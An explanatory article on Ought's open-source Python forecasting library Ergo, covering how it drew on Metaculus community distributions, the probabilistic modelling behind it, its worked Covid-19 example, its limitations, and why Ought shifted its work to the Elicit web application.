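# Ergo, Ought's forecasting library, and why Ought dropped it for Elicit

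## Ought and judgmental forecasting in 2020

Ergo was an open-source Python library for making forecasts. Ought, a non-profit AI research lab, released it in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Forecasters could use it to take predictions from Metaculus, a website where a crowd of users forecasts future events, combine them in a model, and submit the result to Metaculus as a forecast. Ought did not maintain the project for long, and the code's home page, Ought's *Ergo*, now carries a notice that active development has ended. The lab worked instead on Elicit, a web application that began as a forecasting tool and later became an assistant for scientific research.

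Ought built Ergo in the belief that forecasting was held back by its infrastructure, the software that moves questions, models and forecasts between people and platforms. On this view, good forecasters and good statistical tools already existed, but nobody had connected them. Ought later said it dropped Ergo because the bottleneck was research and reasoning, the slow work of finding out what bears on a question and thinking it through, which better infrastructure does not do for forecasters.

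### Before forecasting

Ought's mission was to automate and scale open-ended reasoning, and it took up forecasting later. Open-ended reasoning meant reasoning about questions whose answers nobody can quickly check. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives the examples of which policies would curb climate change and which career a person should choose. Machine learning did well at tasks with a clear score but badly at questions like these.

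The lab saw this as a problem of AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people want. Developers are under pressure to optimise whatever they can measure soon, such as retweets or video views, which Ought described as "signals that look appealing instead of actually being good". People who want to delegate real thinking to a machine therefore need a way to evaluate work that is too complex to judge directly.

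Ought's candidate was factored cognition. Ought (2018) described this as splitting the work of answering a hard question into small pieces that need almost no context, so that a person who does not know the big picture can still supervise each one. The lab tested the idea on people, as stand-ins for future machines. At first the participants broke down the task itself, such as listing all the nouns in a sentence. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, in which participants break down the task of checking someone else's answer, such as deciding whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question about nouns. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. There is also little point in rebuilding answers from fragments where experts can already produce good ones. And the earlier experiments had shown that any interesting task needed an enormous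 tree of sub-tasks.

The trees stayed large. In one set-up, a judge had to determine what a reviewer for the music magazine Pitchfork thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, one of them honest and the other trying to deceive the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question became a new contest of the same kind before a different judge. One tree ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments by 22 people without answering its top-level question. In October 2019 Ought conceded that it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably.

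In January, Ought (2020) reported the results of the last experiment, which used film reviews. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false, and backed the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against it. Each judge then saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the claim passed only if every step did. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full argument, the best way of combining their estimates classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. Of the 11 claims it passed, 10 were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The researchers chose that way of combining estimates after seeing the data, and when they used the median estimate with a threshold of 75%, accuracy dropped to 55%. The estimates probably contained some signal,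 but Ought itself called the method brittle.

According to Ought (2020), the evaluation experiments ended at the end of 2019, and the lab then turned to forecasting. Part of the motive appears in Ought's *AMA*, a 2022 "ask me anything" session, where staff recalled that choosing the right task for these experiments had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the method or the task was at fault. A product with real users removes some of that uncertainty because the users bring the tasks. Forecasters were already working on hard questions in public and recording their answers as numbers.

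### Forecasting as a test of delegation

Ought made the fuller case on 9 October 2020 in *Judgmental forecasting today*. The goal is a machine that thinks as its user would with more knowledge, wisdom and time, and the difficulty is how to train one.

Imitation learning trains a model to copy examples of human work. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI had released a few months earlier, learned this way from text people had written. Such a model may become about as good as the people it copies, but Ought thought it probably wouldn't become much better. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. The program tries something, receives a score, and does more of whatever scored well, which is how DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to beat the best human Go players. But this method works only if scores arrive quickly and often, as they do in Go, where a game ends within hours. A forecast about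 2040 can't be scored until that year.

So a machine needs more than either method to outdo people at long-range forecasting. Ought's candidates, all of which it described as unproven, were factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. If one of them worked for forecasting, people would have some evidence that they can delegate thinking they cannot check and still get thinking they would endorse. This is why Ought called forecasting "a proving ground for aligned delegation of thinking more generally".

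Forecasting is an odd proving ground when the results take twenty years. Presumably, a developer would have to test the system on short-range questions. They could build it without using the outcomes of those questions, see how it did when the events happened, and then trust the same method on longer questions. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a method that works over three months also works over thirty years.

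A more obvious doubt is whether success at forecasting would carry over to other kinds of reasoning. Ought had already seen a small version of this problem in the album-review game, where many of the participants' strategies were, as Ought put it, overfit to the game's rules and to that kind of text. Forecasting also differs from other reasoning in that its answers are probabilities and events eventually settle its questions, whereas no event settles a question such as which career somebody should have chosen.

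Ought's partial reply was that many decisions can be restated as forecasts. "Should we spend $10 million on ads this month?" becomes two conditional forecasts of revenue, one with the ads and one without, and the difference between them shows whether the ads are worth the money. This leaves out thinking of the options and deciding what counts as a good result when money is not the only thing at stake. However, the case for the project did not depend entirely on carry-over, since Ought also thought that cheap, good forecasts would be valuable for their own sake.

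### Judgment and statistics

Ought was interested in judgmental forecasting, which relies mainly on human reasoning and intuition. People use it when there is too little data to train a statistical model, as is usually the case for rare events (a war, a new technology) and for questions about what a particular person or company will do. Statistical forecasting instead extrapolates from past data. A standard example is ARIMA, a family of methods that predict future values in a series from its earlier values and errors.

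Ought placed three cases on a spectrum from statistical to judgmental forecasting. Google's forecasts of its advertising revenue were at the statistical end. Algorithms produce these forecasts in 30-second steps, with plentiful data and immediate feedback, and Ought had no plans to help with them. A draft report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, might arrive was further along. Cotra gathered data and modelled trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms. But Cotra also needed qualitative reasoning to split the question into how much computing power such a system would need and how much would be available, and the experts Cotra consulted gave estimates from their own knowledge rather than from models. Ought expected to be useful for parts of a project like that.

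Ought most wanted to serve the third case. Alex Beal, a forecaster, had asked whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, if President Trump nominated a new justice. Beal answered by decomposition, splitting the question into smaller ones and combining their probabilities using the ordinary rules of probability. Beal based the probabilities on beliefs about Trump and the Court, since no data set contains enough similar cases to extrapolate from.

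Beal's forecast also shows that a forecast can be both judgmental and model-based. Model-based forecasting means computing an answer from explicit assumptions and data. Beal's arithmetic was explicit, but every number that went into it was a judgment. Ergo was meant for this mixture, and its one-line description was a library "for integrating model-based and judgmental forecasting".

In 2020 the pandemic made judgmental forecasting topical by breaking the link between past data and the near future, on which statistical methods depend. Ought pointed to government task forces that had found all of their Covid-19 models wrong at times and resorted to averaging them. It also cited the finance chief of the software company Autodesk, who said current conditions had made every earlier model useless.

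### Metaculus and the community distribution

Most of the judgmental forecasts that Ergo dealt with came from Metaculus, a site founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin. Its users answer precisely worded questions, such as how many Covid-19 infections there will be in a given year, and the site scores their forecasts once the answer is known. Metaculus explains that its users state their probabilities directly and the site combines them, whereas traders in a prediction market buy and sell shares in an outcome.

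For a yes-or-no question a user gives one probability. A question about a quantity or a date calls for a whole probability distribution, a curve that is high over the likely values and low over the unlikely ones, so that the area under any stretch of it gives the chance that the answer falls there. The user shapes the curve with sliders, one of which moves the peak while others change the spread. If one hump is not enough, the user can add more, up to five, and give each a weight. Each hump is a logistic curve, a bell shape with somewhat heavier tails than the familiar normal curve, and the forecast is their weighted sum:

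p(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₖfₖ(x), where the weights add up to 1 and k is at most 5.

With a logistic mixture, someone who thinks a vaccine will probably arrive early next year, but that a failed trial would delay it by two years, might put a weight of 0.7 on a narrow hump at the early date and 0.3 on a broad one later.

The community distribution is the combined forecast of all the users on one question. Metaculus currently keeps only each person's latest forecast, gives more weight to recent ones, and takes a median for probabilities, which limits the effect of a few extreme answers. In its own example, three people give an event probabilities of 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community forecast is 60%. If the person who gave 60% withdraws, it becomes 50%. The details may have differed in 2020, but the community distribution still gave model-builders a ready-made judgment, including its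 uncertainty, on questions they might know little about.

### Probabilistic programming

To use a distribution inside a calculation, a forecaster needs a way to compute with numbers that are not known exactly. Probabilistic programming does this by letting people write the calculation as ordinary code in which some of the values are random draws. Two of Ergo's functions are enough for an example. Suppose that somebody is organising an outdoor event and wants to know how many people will come:

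```
visitors = ergo.lognormal_from_interval(10, 100)
total = visitors * 2 if ergo.flip(0.5) else visitors
```

The first line draws a number from a skewed bell curve that never falls below zero and puts 90% of its probability between 10 and 100. The second line tosses a fair coin for the weather and doubles the number if it is sunny. One run gives only one possible attendance, but several thousand runs give a distribution without anyone having to work out a formula for the combined curve. The middle value is about 45, and 90% of the runs land between roughly 12 and 160.

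A program like this, which draws its uncertain inputs at random and computes an outcome from them, is a generative model. Probabilistic programming languages also supply general algorithms for inferring the likely inputs from a known outcome. If 150 people came, a forecaster could use such an algorithm to infer that the sun had probably shone and that the first number had probably been high. In Ergo, the random draws could come from a community distribution as well as from the forecaster's own guesses.

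### Dates

Ergo's release can be dated only roughly. Ought's *Introducing Ergo* announced it on the pandemic section of Metaculus, with sample models of case counts and lockdown lengths, so it came out after the pandemic had taken hold. Elicit followed within months. Ought's *Introducing Elicit* presented an early version that handled only numerical questions on linear scales. By 28 July, when *Delegate a forecast* (2020) appeared on the discussion site LessWrong, Ought was asking readers there for their thoughts on the tool.

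In mid-2020 Ought moved from code to a web application, both for forecasting. It shifted from forecasting to research assistance later and more gradually. The research features that jungofthewon (2020) offered to testers in *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* were still meant for forecasters.

- **Probably the first half of 2020:** Ought releases Ergo.
- **Mid-2020, probably by 28 July:** Ought introduces Elicit on Metaculus as a tool for turning beliefs into probabilities.
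- **16 December 2020:** Ought invites testers to try research-assistant features in Elicit that run on GPT-3.
- **9 August 2022:** Ought holds its question-and-answer session, by which time Elicit is a research assistant for reviewing scientific literature.

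## The case for better infrastructure, and how Ergo worked

Ought argued for building Ergo in the short "Philosophy" section of the library's README, the page that introduces the code. The argument starts with what already existed in 2020. Platforms such as Metaculus were collecting predictions, and a few people, known as superforecasters, had long records of unusual accuracy. Programmers had probabilistic programming languages, free tools for handling data, and neural networks that could learn complicated relationships.

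According to Ought, nobody had joined these pieces into a productive workflow. Getting data into or out of a prediction platform was difficult, and posting a new question took a long time. Questions weren't linked to decisions, or even to other questions on the same site. Forecasters didn't spell out their reasoning, so nobody could automate it. As a result, few people built models or used the platforms, methods improved slowly, and people made most decisions without a systematic forecast. Better infrastructure would connect the pieces and make good forecasts possible on a much larger scale.

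Ozzie Gooen, who built another prediction platform called Foretold, shared this diagnosis. He had talked to several organisations in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) that ran forecasts internally. Almost all of them made do with Google Docs, and Gooen thought the lack of easy support for private groups was one of the main bottlenecks. This is a toolmaker's impression from a handful of conversations. The organisations also already wanted forecasts, whereas Ought's argument depends on better tools drawing in people who weren't forecasting at all.

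That last step is the weak one. Someone could have perfect access to Metaculus and still not build a model, because working out what belongs in the model takes a weekend. Two of the gaps that Ought listed aren't really about connecting software: human judgments don't scale, and models often leave out relevant considerations. A library can let a forecaster use the crowd's judgment as one of a model's inputs, which helps a little with the problem of missing considerations, but somebody still has to decide what the inputs are.

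### The Covid-19 program

The README's main example is a program of about twenty lines. Metaculus had separate questions on how many people Covid-19 would infect in 2020, how many it would kill, and the ratio of deaths to infections. The crowd's three answers should be consistent, since the first two determine the third. But people answered each question separately, and the platform did not connect them.

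The program first logs in to Metaculus and loads the three questions by their ID numbers. It then defines a generative model, and the core of the model is three lines:

```
infections = q_infections.sample_community()
ratio = q_ratio.sample_community()
deaths = infections * ratio
```

Each of the first two lines draws one number at random from a community distribution, so values the crowd considers more likely come up more often. One run might draw 40 million infections and a ratio of 0.5%, which gives 200,000 deaths. The model also tags the result with a name so that Ergo records it.

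Next, the program runs the model 5,000 times and produces a table with one row per run. The random seed is fixed by default, so repeating the calculation with the same inputs gives the same table. The last line passes the samples to a function that turns them into a curve and submits it to Metaculus as the user's forecast of deaths.

This is a useful check, but the short program treats deaths as the forecast to correct and has no way to determine which of the three distributions deserves the most trust. If the crowd had good reasons for its forecast of deaths and was mostly guessing about infections, since many infected people never got tested, it would make more sense to divide deaths by the ratio and correct the forecast of infections. Ought also had a notebook that used the model to move the community distributions towards consistency with each other.

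### From a distribution to a number

A computer can easily produce a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. To draw from another distribution, a program can use the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the answer is at or below each value. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1 and returns the value at which the cumulative curve reaches that height. The curve rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest around the most likely values, so more of the random numbers lead to those values.

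Ought's *Source code for ergo.platforms.foretold* does this for questions on Foretold. The platform supplies the curve as a list of points, and Ergo connects them with straight lines. Suppose the crowd gives a 60% chance that infections are at or below 30 million and an 80% chance that they are at or below 50 million, with no points in between. A random height of 0.7 is halfway between 0.6 and 0.8, so the draw is halfway between 30 million and 50 million, or 40 million.

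For Metaculus questions, Ergo sampled from the community distribution as a histogram, picking each bar with probability proportional to its height. Each question has a range, and some let users put probability above or below it. Ergo could tell how much probability lay outside the range but not where, and Ought wrote in the documentation that "we place it arbitrarily". If the crowd put 5% of its probability above the top of the range for infections, one draw in twenty would have an arbitrary value. Those draws would produce many of the highest death tolls, and people often want a forecast of the worst case.

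### Sending a forecast back

Submitting to Metaculus meant going the other way, from 5,000 numbers to a formula. Metaculus accepted a logistic mixture with a limited number of humps, and it described them on a normalised scale, on which the question's range runs from 0 to 1. For a question with a linear scale, the conversion is

u = (x − min) / (max − min)

so on a question that runs from 0 to 200 million infections, 40 million becomes 0.2. Other questions use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios.

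Ergo then fitted the mixture, which means choosing the humps so that the curve matches the samples. Each hump has a centre m, a width s and a weight w. Analytica's *Logistic distribution* gives the cumulative distribution of a single hump as F(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − m)/s)). The slope of F is the bell-shaped density, and the density of the whole mixture is the weighted sum

p(u) = Σ wᵢ e^(−zᵢ) / (sᵢ (1 + e^(−zᵢ))²), where zᵢ = (u − mᵢ) / sᵢ.

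Finally, Ergo clipped the centres and widths, because Metaculus rejected values outside certain limits. For example, it widened any hump that was narrower than the minimum. The submitted forecast could therefore differ from the model's, both because a few smooth humps can't reproduce every shape and because of the clipping. Before submitting, users could call one function to plot the raw samples and, optionally, the fitted curve or the community's prediction for comparison.

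### What the program leaves out

As an example of how the Covid-19 program handles uncertainty, suppose there is a 90% chance that infections are between 10 and 100 million, and a 90% chance that the fatality ratio is between 0.2% and 1%. These numbers are made up and don't come from Metaculus. Suppose also that both distributions are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of each quantity follows a normal curve.

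The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the two ends of the interval multiplied together. The middle 90% of a normal curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of its mean, so the interval also fixes the spread of the logarithm, σ:

- **Infections:** the median is √(10 × 100) = 31.6 million, and σ = ln(100/10) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.700.
- **Fatality ratio:** the median is √(0.2 × 1) = 0.447%, and σ = ln(1/0.2) / (2 × 1.645) = 0.489.

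Multiplying two quantities adds their logarithms, so deaths are lognormal too, with a median of 31.6 million × 0.447%, or about 141,000. The spread depends on how the two inputs are correlated. If they are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, and σ for deaths is √(0.700² + 0.489²) = 0.854. The 90% interval then runs from about 35,000 to 576,000, a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.854) = 4.07 below and above the median. Sampling noise is minor by comparison, since with 5,000 runs each end would usually land within about 5% of these values.

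If the inputs are perfectly correlated, so that a high number of infections always comes with a high ratio, the standard deviations add instead. σ is then 1.189, the factor is 7.07, and the interval runs from 20,000 (10 million × 0.2%) to 1 million (100 million × 1%). If the correlation is perfect but negative, the standard deviations subtract and most of the uncertainty cancels.

| How infections and the ratio move together | σ for deaths | Median | 90% interval |
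|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect negative correlation | 0.211 | 141,000 | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Independent | 0.854 | 141,000 | 35,000 to 576,000 |
| Perfect positive correlation | 1.189 | 141,000 | 20,000 to 1 million |

The README's program makes its two draws separately, so it assumes independence, and it's not obvious that this is even roughly right. A large epidemic might overwhelm hospitals and push the ratio up, in which case the program's interval is too narrow. But much of the uncertainty in 2020 was about undetected infections. If there were many of them, infections were higher and the ratio was lower for the same number of deaths, and the program's interval is too wide. The median is the same in either case, so a forecaster who looked only at the median wouldn't notice the problem.

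Better access to Metaculus wouldn't have solved this, because the site collected one distribution per question and so had no correlation for Ergo to download. A programmer could add one by hand. On Foretold, for example, they could use the same random height for both questions, or one height and its mirror image for a negative correlation. But the forecaster would first have to think about the epidemic and decide whether a positive or negative correlation was closer to the truth.

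### Other inputs, and working backwards

When no platform had a suitable question, forecasters could supply their own distributions. The most convenient way was to give a 90% interval, as in the example above, and Ought's *Ergo documentation* (2020) lists functions that turn an interval into a normal curve, a lognormal curve or half of a normal curve. Others covered coin tosses, choices from a list, and rates estimated from a count of past successes. This suits judgmental forecasting well, since someone who has never thought about standard deviations may still be able to name a low figure and a high one. (An interval of this kind is still only as good as the person's sense of their own uncertainty.)

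Sometimes a forecaster knows something about the outcome and wants to work backwards, as with the outdoor event where 150 people turned up. The forecaster adds a condition, and Ought's *Source code for ergo.ppl*, the module that runs the models, discards every run that fails it until 5,000 have passed. Almost no runs would produce exactly 150 visitors, so suppose the condition is between 140 and 160. About 2% of runs pass, so Ergo needs some 240,000 runs to collect 5,000, and the weather is sunny in about 85% of the 5,000. This is fine for a toy problem, but with several observations that each rule out most of the runs, the wait soon becomes impractically long. The conditions also have to be all or nothing. The module stops with an error if a model gives some runs more weight than others, which is how a forecaster would normally include noisy evidence.

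The README describes a better method, variational inference. It searches a family of simple curves for the one closest to the distribution that the observations imply. Ergo got this method from Pyro, an existing probabilistic programming language, through a thin layer of code that made Pyro's functions easier to read.

At some point Ought replaced Pyro with NumPyro, a lightweight relative that accepts nearly the same model code but does its calculations with JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. Ought only partly updated the README, which still lists Pyro as a feature but has an installation example that shows a coin toss returning a JAX array. The switch changed little for people writing simple models, but it seems to have made Ergo worse for fitting models to data. The new module has no variational inference, and *Inference*, Ought's documentation page on the subject, covers only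 tagging a value and running a model. NumPyro has good inference algorithms, but Ergo's module doesn't call them.

### Foretold and PredictIt

Ergo also worked with two other platforms. Foretold was in some ways a better fit than Metaculus, because Ozzie Gooen had designed it to let users' bots make forecasts and earn their own scores. It could also store cumulative distributions of any shape, so Ergo didn't have to fit humps to the samples. Instead, Ergo sorted the samples into bins of equal width and sent Foretold the running total as a curve, with 20 points unless the user asked for more.

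The default was rather coarse for skewed forecasts. In the illustrative example with independent inputs, a few of the 5,000 samples would reach 2 or 3 million deaths, so the bins would have to cover that whole range. More than half of the samples would usually fall in the first of the 19 bins, and the submitted forecast would lose nearly all detail about the most likely death tolls. A user who noticed this could raise the number of points to as many as 1,000.

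PredictIt is a prediction market for yes-or-no outcomes. Ought's *Source code for ergo.platforms.predictit* let a model read the current prices and draw a yes or no at random from the market's prediction. The code has no function for placing a trade, so a forecaster who disagreed with the market could not bet against it with this code.

### Notebooks

Most people probably first encountered Ergo in a notebook, a document that mixes text, code and the code's results. The notebooks ran in Colab, a free Google service, so nobody had to install anything. A newcomer opened one in a browser, ran it from top to bottom, then changed the questions or the model and ran it again. An early version of the instructions, preserved in a copy of the README, also told users to enter their Metaculus username and password, which is why Ought's *Notebook Style* asks contributors to remove passwords before sharing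 their work.

Ought's own notebooks were nearly all about Covid-19. One loaded several questions, computed answers from outside data and assumptions about how the virus spread, and submitted them. Another version of that notebook inferred how fast cases had grown before and after lockdowns. The closest thing to a tutorial used part of a model of the epidemic in El Paso, Texas.

A notebook makes a forecaster's workflow explicit, which was one of the aims in the "Philosophy" section. Anyone who knew Python could read the assumptions, change one and see what happened, but many good forecasters presumably didn't know it. When Ought announced Ergo, it invited people who weren't familiar with Python to ask for help, and said it would consider building a model for them if that fitted its plans for the library, an offer that could work for a few dozen people at most.

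Contributing took even more skill. Ought's *Contribute to Ergo notebooks* asks people to run their notebook in Colab, save it with its results, run a command that makes a second copy that is easier to compare with earlier versions, and then propose the change on GitHub. People working on the library itself couldn't run the Metaculus tests without a secret file. Ought's *Contribute to Ergo core* tells them to ask for the file or let an automated service run the tests.

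### Unfinished work

Ought described Ergo as "Pre-alpha, or whatever the earliest possible stage is", and warned that its functions and the way to call them were still changing. Most of the notebooks were rough scratchpads that used Ergo in inconsistent ways, and Ought labelled five of them outdated. Ought was still working on better documentation and a clearer way to write models when development stopped.

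The README also has a list of planned features that Ought never marked as done:

- Connections to every prediction platform, with ways to search for questions, post new ones from code and track changes in community distributions.
- Ready-made parts for models, including simple decompositions, summaries of vague questions such as what will happen to the economy next year, and ways to adjust a quantitative model for qualitative considerations.
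- Forecasts from models whose variables have to stay close to the community distributions.
- Shared repositories where people could publish their models and fetch other people's.

The list is slightly out of date, since the Metaculus documentation describes a function that reports how far the community's median has moved since a given day. One of the more substantial items, keeping a model's variables close to the community distributions, would have fixed the one-way correction in the Covid-19 program, because all three of the crowd's answers could then have influenced each other. It would probably also have required the weighted runs that the later module rejects.

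The qualitative adjustments mattered most to Ought's larger aim. On a version of its research page, Ought said it wanted "automated forecasts that are sensitive to qualitative arguments". In Ergo as it stood, an argument could affect a forecast only if a person turned it into a number or a line of code, or if the Metaculus crowd had already taken it into account. Ought also complained in the "Philosophy" section that forecasting questions had no connection to decisions, but neither the finished nor the planned features would have provided one.

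## The case for research and reasoning, and the move to Elicit

In August 2022 a programmer asked Ought why it seemed to have abandoned Ergo. The programmer had started writing a library for handling forecasting data sets, which would have duplicated some of Ergo's code, and was considering merging the two. Ought's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller, posting as stuhlmueller, replied that while working on forecasting, the team had realised that for many questions "the bottleneck isn't forecasting infrastructure per se" but the research and reasoning that go into a good forecast. Ought had therefore decided to focus on those.

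In the reply, Stuhlmüller praised projects similar to Ergo, including Squiggle, a language for writing uncertain estimates, and called further development of Ergo a valuable contribution. The licence already let anyone reuse the code. But Ought had only ten people and had to concentrate on its main project, so it wasn't going to maintain the library. Stuhlmüller offered to spend a few hours explaining what Ought had learned from Ergo if a successor attracted five or more regular users. This low threshold suggests that Stuhlmüller didn't expect a large audience for this kind of software.

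Stuhlmüller gave this brief account about two years after the event, when he was building a research assistant and had some reason to think research was the bottleneck. But he had worked on programming languages for probabilistic models as a doctoral student, so he probably wasn't inclined to underrate them.

Jungwon Byun, who founded Elicit with Stuhlmüller, gave a fuller account in *Supervise the Process of AI Research*, an April 2024 episode of the Latent Space podcast. Ought had first considered building a tool for literature reviews, but expected many others to do the same, so it chose geopolitical forecasting, with questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. After a few months of work on Elicit, Byun recalled, the team realised that what stopped people from making interesting predictions was "much more on the research side" than on the probabilistic side. GPT-3 had also come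 out, and its general abilities made a broader research assistant look possible.

The two accounts agree about the bottleneck, but Byun's is about the web application rather than the Python library. Byun also gives a second reason for the change: a new technology had made a different product feasible. Ought could have been right to take that opportunity even if forecasting infrastructure was still a serious obstacle.

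Some evidence also predates the change. In *Judgmental forecasting today*, Ought called research "the most time consuming part of the forecasting workflow". As a made-up example, suppose a forecast takes an hour, including 50 minutes of research and thinking. Software that did everything else instantly would save ten minutes, so a forecaster could make 20% more forecasts, but they would be no better informed. Software that halved the research and thinking time would save 25 minutes, enough for about 70% more forecasts.

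This argument works best for people who already forecast. Ergo also shut out people who couldn't program, and Ought dealt with that obstacle first.

### From code to a web application

Ought built Elicit on top of Ergo, but Elicit's users didn't need to write code. They entered their beliefs in a browser as bins or percentiles. A bin is a range with a probability, such as a 40% chance that something happens between 2030 and 2050. A percentile is a value that the answer has a given chance of falling below. Elicit fitted a curve to these entries, plotted it, and calculated other probabilities from it. If one of those looked wrong, users changed their entries.

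The entries didn't have to be complete or consistent, and bins could overlap. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance of happening before 2030, a 40% chance between 2030 and 2050, and a 50% chance after that. The total is 120%, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. Dividing each by 1.2 gives 25%, 33% and 42%, and one user described relying on Elicit to rescale probabilities in this way. Rescaling is convenient, but it assumes that the user overestimated everything in the same proportion. Someone who had forgotten that the event might never happen would need to reconsider the numbers, which is presumably why Elicit showed the plot and the implied probabilities.

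Ought thought that using bins and percentiles in Elicit was more accessible than coding a distribution in Python or working out whether it was lognormal and what its variance was. Ergo's interval functions already let people avoid working out the variance, but they still had to choose a type of curve. Elicit was particularly useful for oddly shaped distributions. For example, a forecast of Ebola deaths by the end of 2020 needed a sharp lower cutoff at the number of people who had already died, and a forecast of SpaceX's value in 2030 had several peaks.

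Elicit also kept a record of the forecaster's reasoning. Users could attach a note to a particular range or percentile and save each version of a forecast. Once the answer was known, they could look back and see whether they had missed a consideration or given one too much weight. They could also ask other people for forecasts and notes on the same question. But Ought wrote that most of Elicit's value at this stage came from giving people somewhere to organise, store and share thoughts they had come up with themselves.

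Byun, who posts as jungofthewon, was willing to give up some precision to make forecasting easier. In a discussion of forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, Byun argued that a loosely defined question can be better than a precise one if it gets more people to share their beliefs. People define AGI differently for good reasons, and a strict definition might keep those reasons from coming up. Byun thought the conversation around public predictions was at least as valuable as their precision. This is plausible for a discussion, but nobody can score a forecast whose author never settled what would count as AGI.

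The move to a web application also had a disadvantage. When the crowd's forecast of infections changed, a forecaster could rerun Ergo's Covid-19 program to get a new forecast of deaths. Somebody who had typed percentiles for deaths into Elicit had to notice the change, work out what it implied and type new ones. Other people also couldn't replace one assumption and rerun the calculation, because the assumptions behind an Elicit curve appeared only in its notes, if the author had written any. When Ought introduced Elicit to Metaculus users, it hoped to later let them relate one forecast to another, for example by requiring event X to come after event Y, which programmers could already do in Ergo.

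### Predicting another person's conclusions

In 2020 forecasters also experimented with amplified forecasting, in which people forecast what a chosen person would conclude after more information or thought. If this works, judgments that take little effort can stand in for that person's more laborious work. It also avoids the delay in scoring long-range forecasts, because the chosen person can study a question about 2030 and give an informed view within weeks.

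The chosen person doesn't have to study every question. In an earlier experiment, forecasters predicted what Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a generalist researcher, would conclude about various historical claims, and Van Nostrand evaluated a random sample of them. As long as the forecasters don't know which claims are in the sample, they have a reason to take all of them seriously.

On 30 June 2020, Metaculus opened a question of this kind about what Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, would predict, once informed, for the computing power used in the largest machine-learning training run before 2030. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) reports a median of 12.3 from 23 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution between 9.0 and 16.4 and a 6.2% chance of a value above 30. (These can't be plain counts of operations, so the scale was presumably logarithmic or used a very large unit.)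 Forecasting closed on 8 July, and Metaculus planned to resolve the question on 26 July, but it resolved as "ambiguous". The crowd's forecast was therefore never scored, so the question provides no evidence about whether the crowd could predict Shlegeris's answer.

The design resembles that of a competition Ought ran in July, so Ought was probably involved in the Shlegeris question too. For the competition, Ought asked Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, when a majority of AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns. Shah first published a distribution based on current beliefs. Participants then tried to change Shah's mind in the comments, and used Elicit to predict the distribution Shah would give after reading all the comments.

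This time there was a result. Shah raised the probability that a majority already agreed from 0.1% to 3%, and the probability that it would happen after 2100 or never from 35% to 40%. Ethan Perez won the prize for the most accurate prediction. He kept the shape of Shah's original curve and lowered the probability after 2100 by less than the other entrants did, so the best strategy was apparently to expect Shah not to change much. Shah had raised the probability after 2100, so even Perez got the direction of that change wrong.

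Another entrant estimated how much Shah would move by looking at the number of comments on each side and their upvotes. This is a sensible way to predict Shah, but it involves no research into what AGI researchers believe. If most forecasters did the same, Shah would learn little from their combined forecast that wasn't already in the comments. Ought gave the second prize for comments, and drew the winner, Jacob Pfau, by a lottery in which each comment's chance depended on how much it had changed Shah's mind. Elicit made it easy to draw and share the curves, but the changes in Shah's view came from information and arguments that people had written as ordinary text.

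### Forecasts on request

At the end of July 2020, in *Delegate a forecast*, Ought invited LessWrong readers to send it questions to forecast, provided the answer was a number or a date. Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland would do most of the forecasting, spending up to an hour on each question and 10 to 15 hours in all. Ought wanted to learn which predictions people would delegate, whether a distribution could convey information better than text, and what got lost in turning a natural question into a precise one.

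One exchange gave a clear answer to the last of these. A reader was considering an outdoor event near Berkeley in December, where about 250 people would sing and shout for three hours in groups 30 feet apart. The reader asked whether anyone would catch Covid-19, and the forecaster predicted the expected number of infections, assuming groups of ten. The reader then explained that people in the same group shared a house and would probably infect each other anyway, so the question had been only about infections between groups. The forecaster agreed that this would have called for a different approach.

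The forecaster made this mistake by misunderstanding the question, so neither better infrastructure nor more research would have prevented it. The forecaster had also done the calculation in a separate spreadsheet, and suggested that the reader add a row to adjust for the event being outdoors. So when a forecast needed a model that somebody else could change, the forecaster built it outside Elicit.

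Other answers depended mainly on research. To predict when 30% of American adults would own augmented-reality glasses or something similar, the forecaster looked up how long earlier devices had taken to reach that share (19 years for smartphones, three for tablets), how many people already used the technology, and when Apple and Facebook planned to release products. The median forecast was 1 March 2029. The distribution summarizes the forecaster's uncertainty, but a reader would have had little reason to believe it without these facts.

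An hour wasn't always enough time to research a question. A reader asked how many logical qubits the leading commercial quantum computer would have by 2030. A logical qubit is a reliable unit of quantum information that engineers build out of many unreliable physical ones. The forecaster, who had no background in quantum computing, answered a different question by extrapolating from the number of physical qubits in current machines. The forecaster for the Berkeley event also said they were uncertain about several variables because they didn't have time to research them in depth.

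Ought ran the same experiment on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked when OpenAI's paid interface to its models would have earned $100 million, assuming it ever did. The forecaster split the question into several smaller ones, arrived at a median of 17 April 2022, and gave the reader a blank distribution to fill in if they disagreed. This was a good way to continue the conversation, but the reader would still have needed a reason to choose a different date.

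These exchanges support Ought's later view of the bottleneck, but the experiment was likely to favour that view. The forecasters worked for the company that made the tool and had no trouble using it, and the time limit left little time for research. A newcomer with a full day might have had enough time for research but struggled to express a belief as a distribution.

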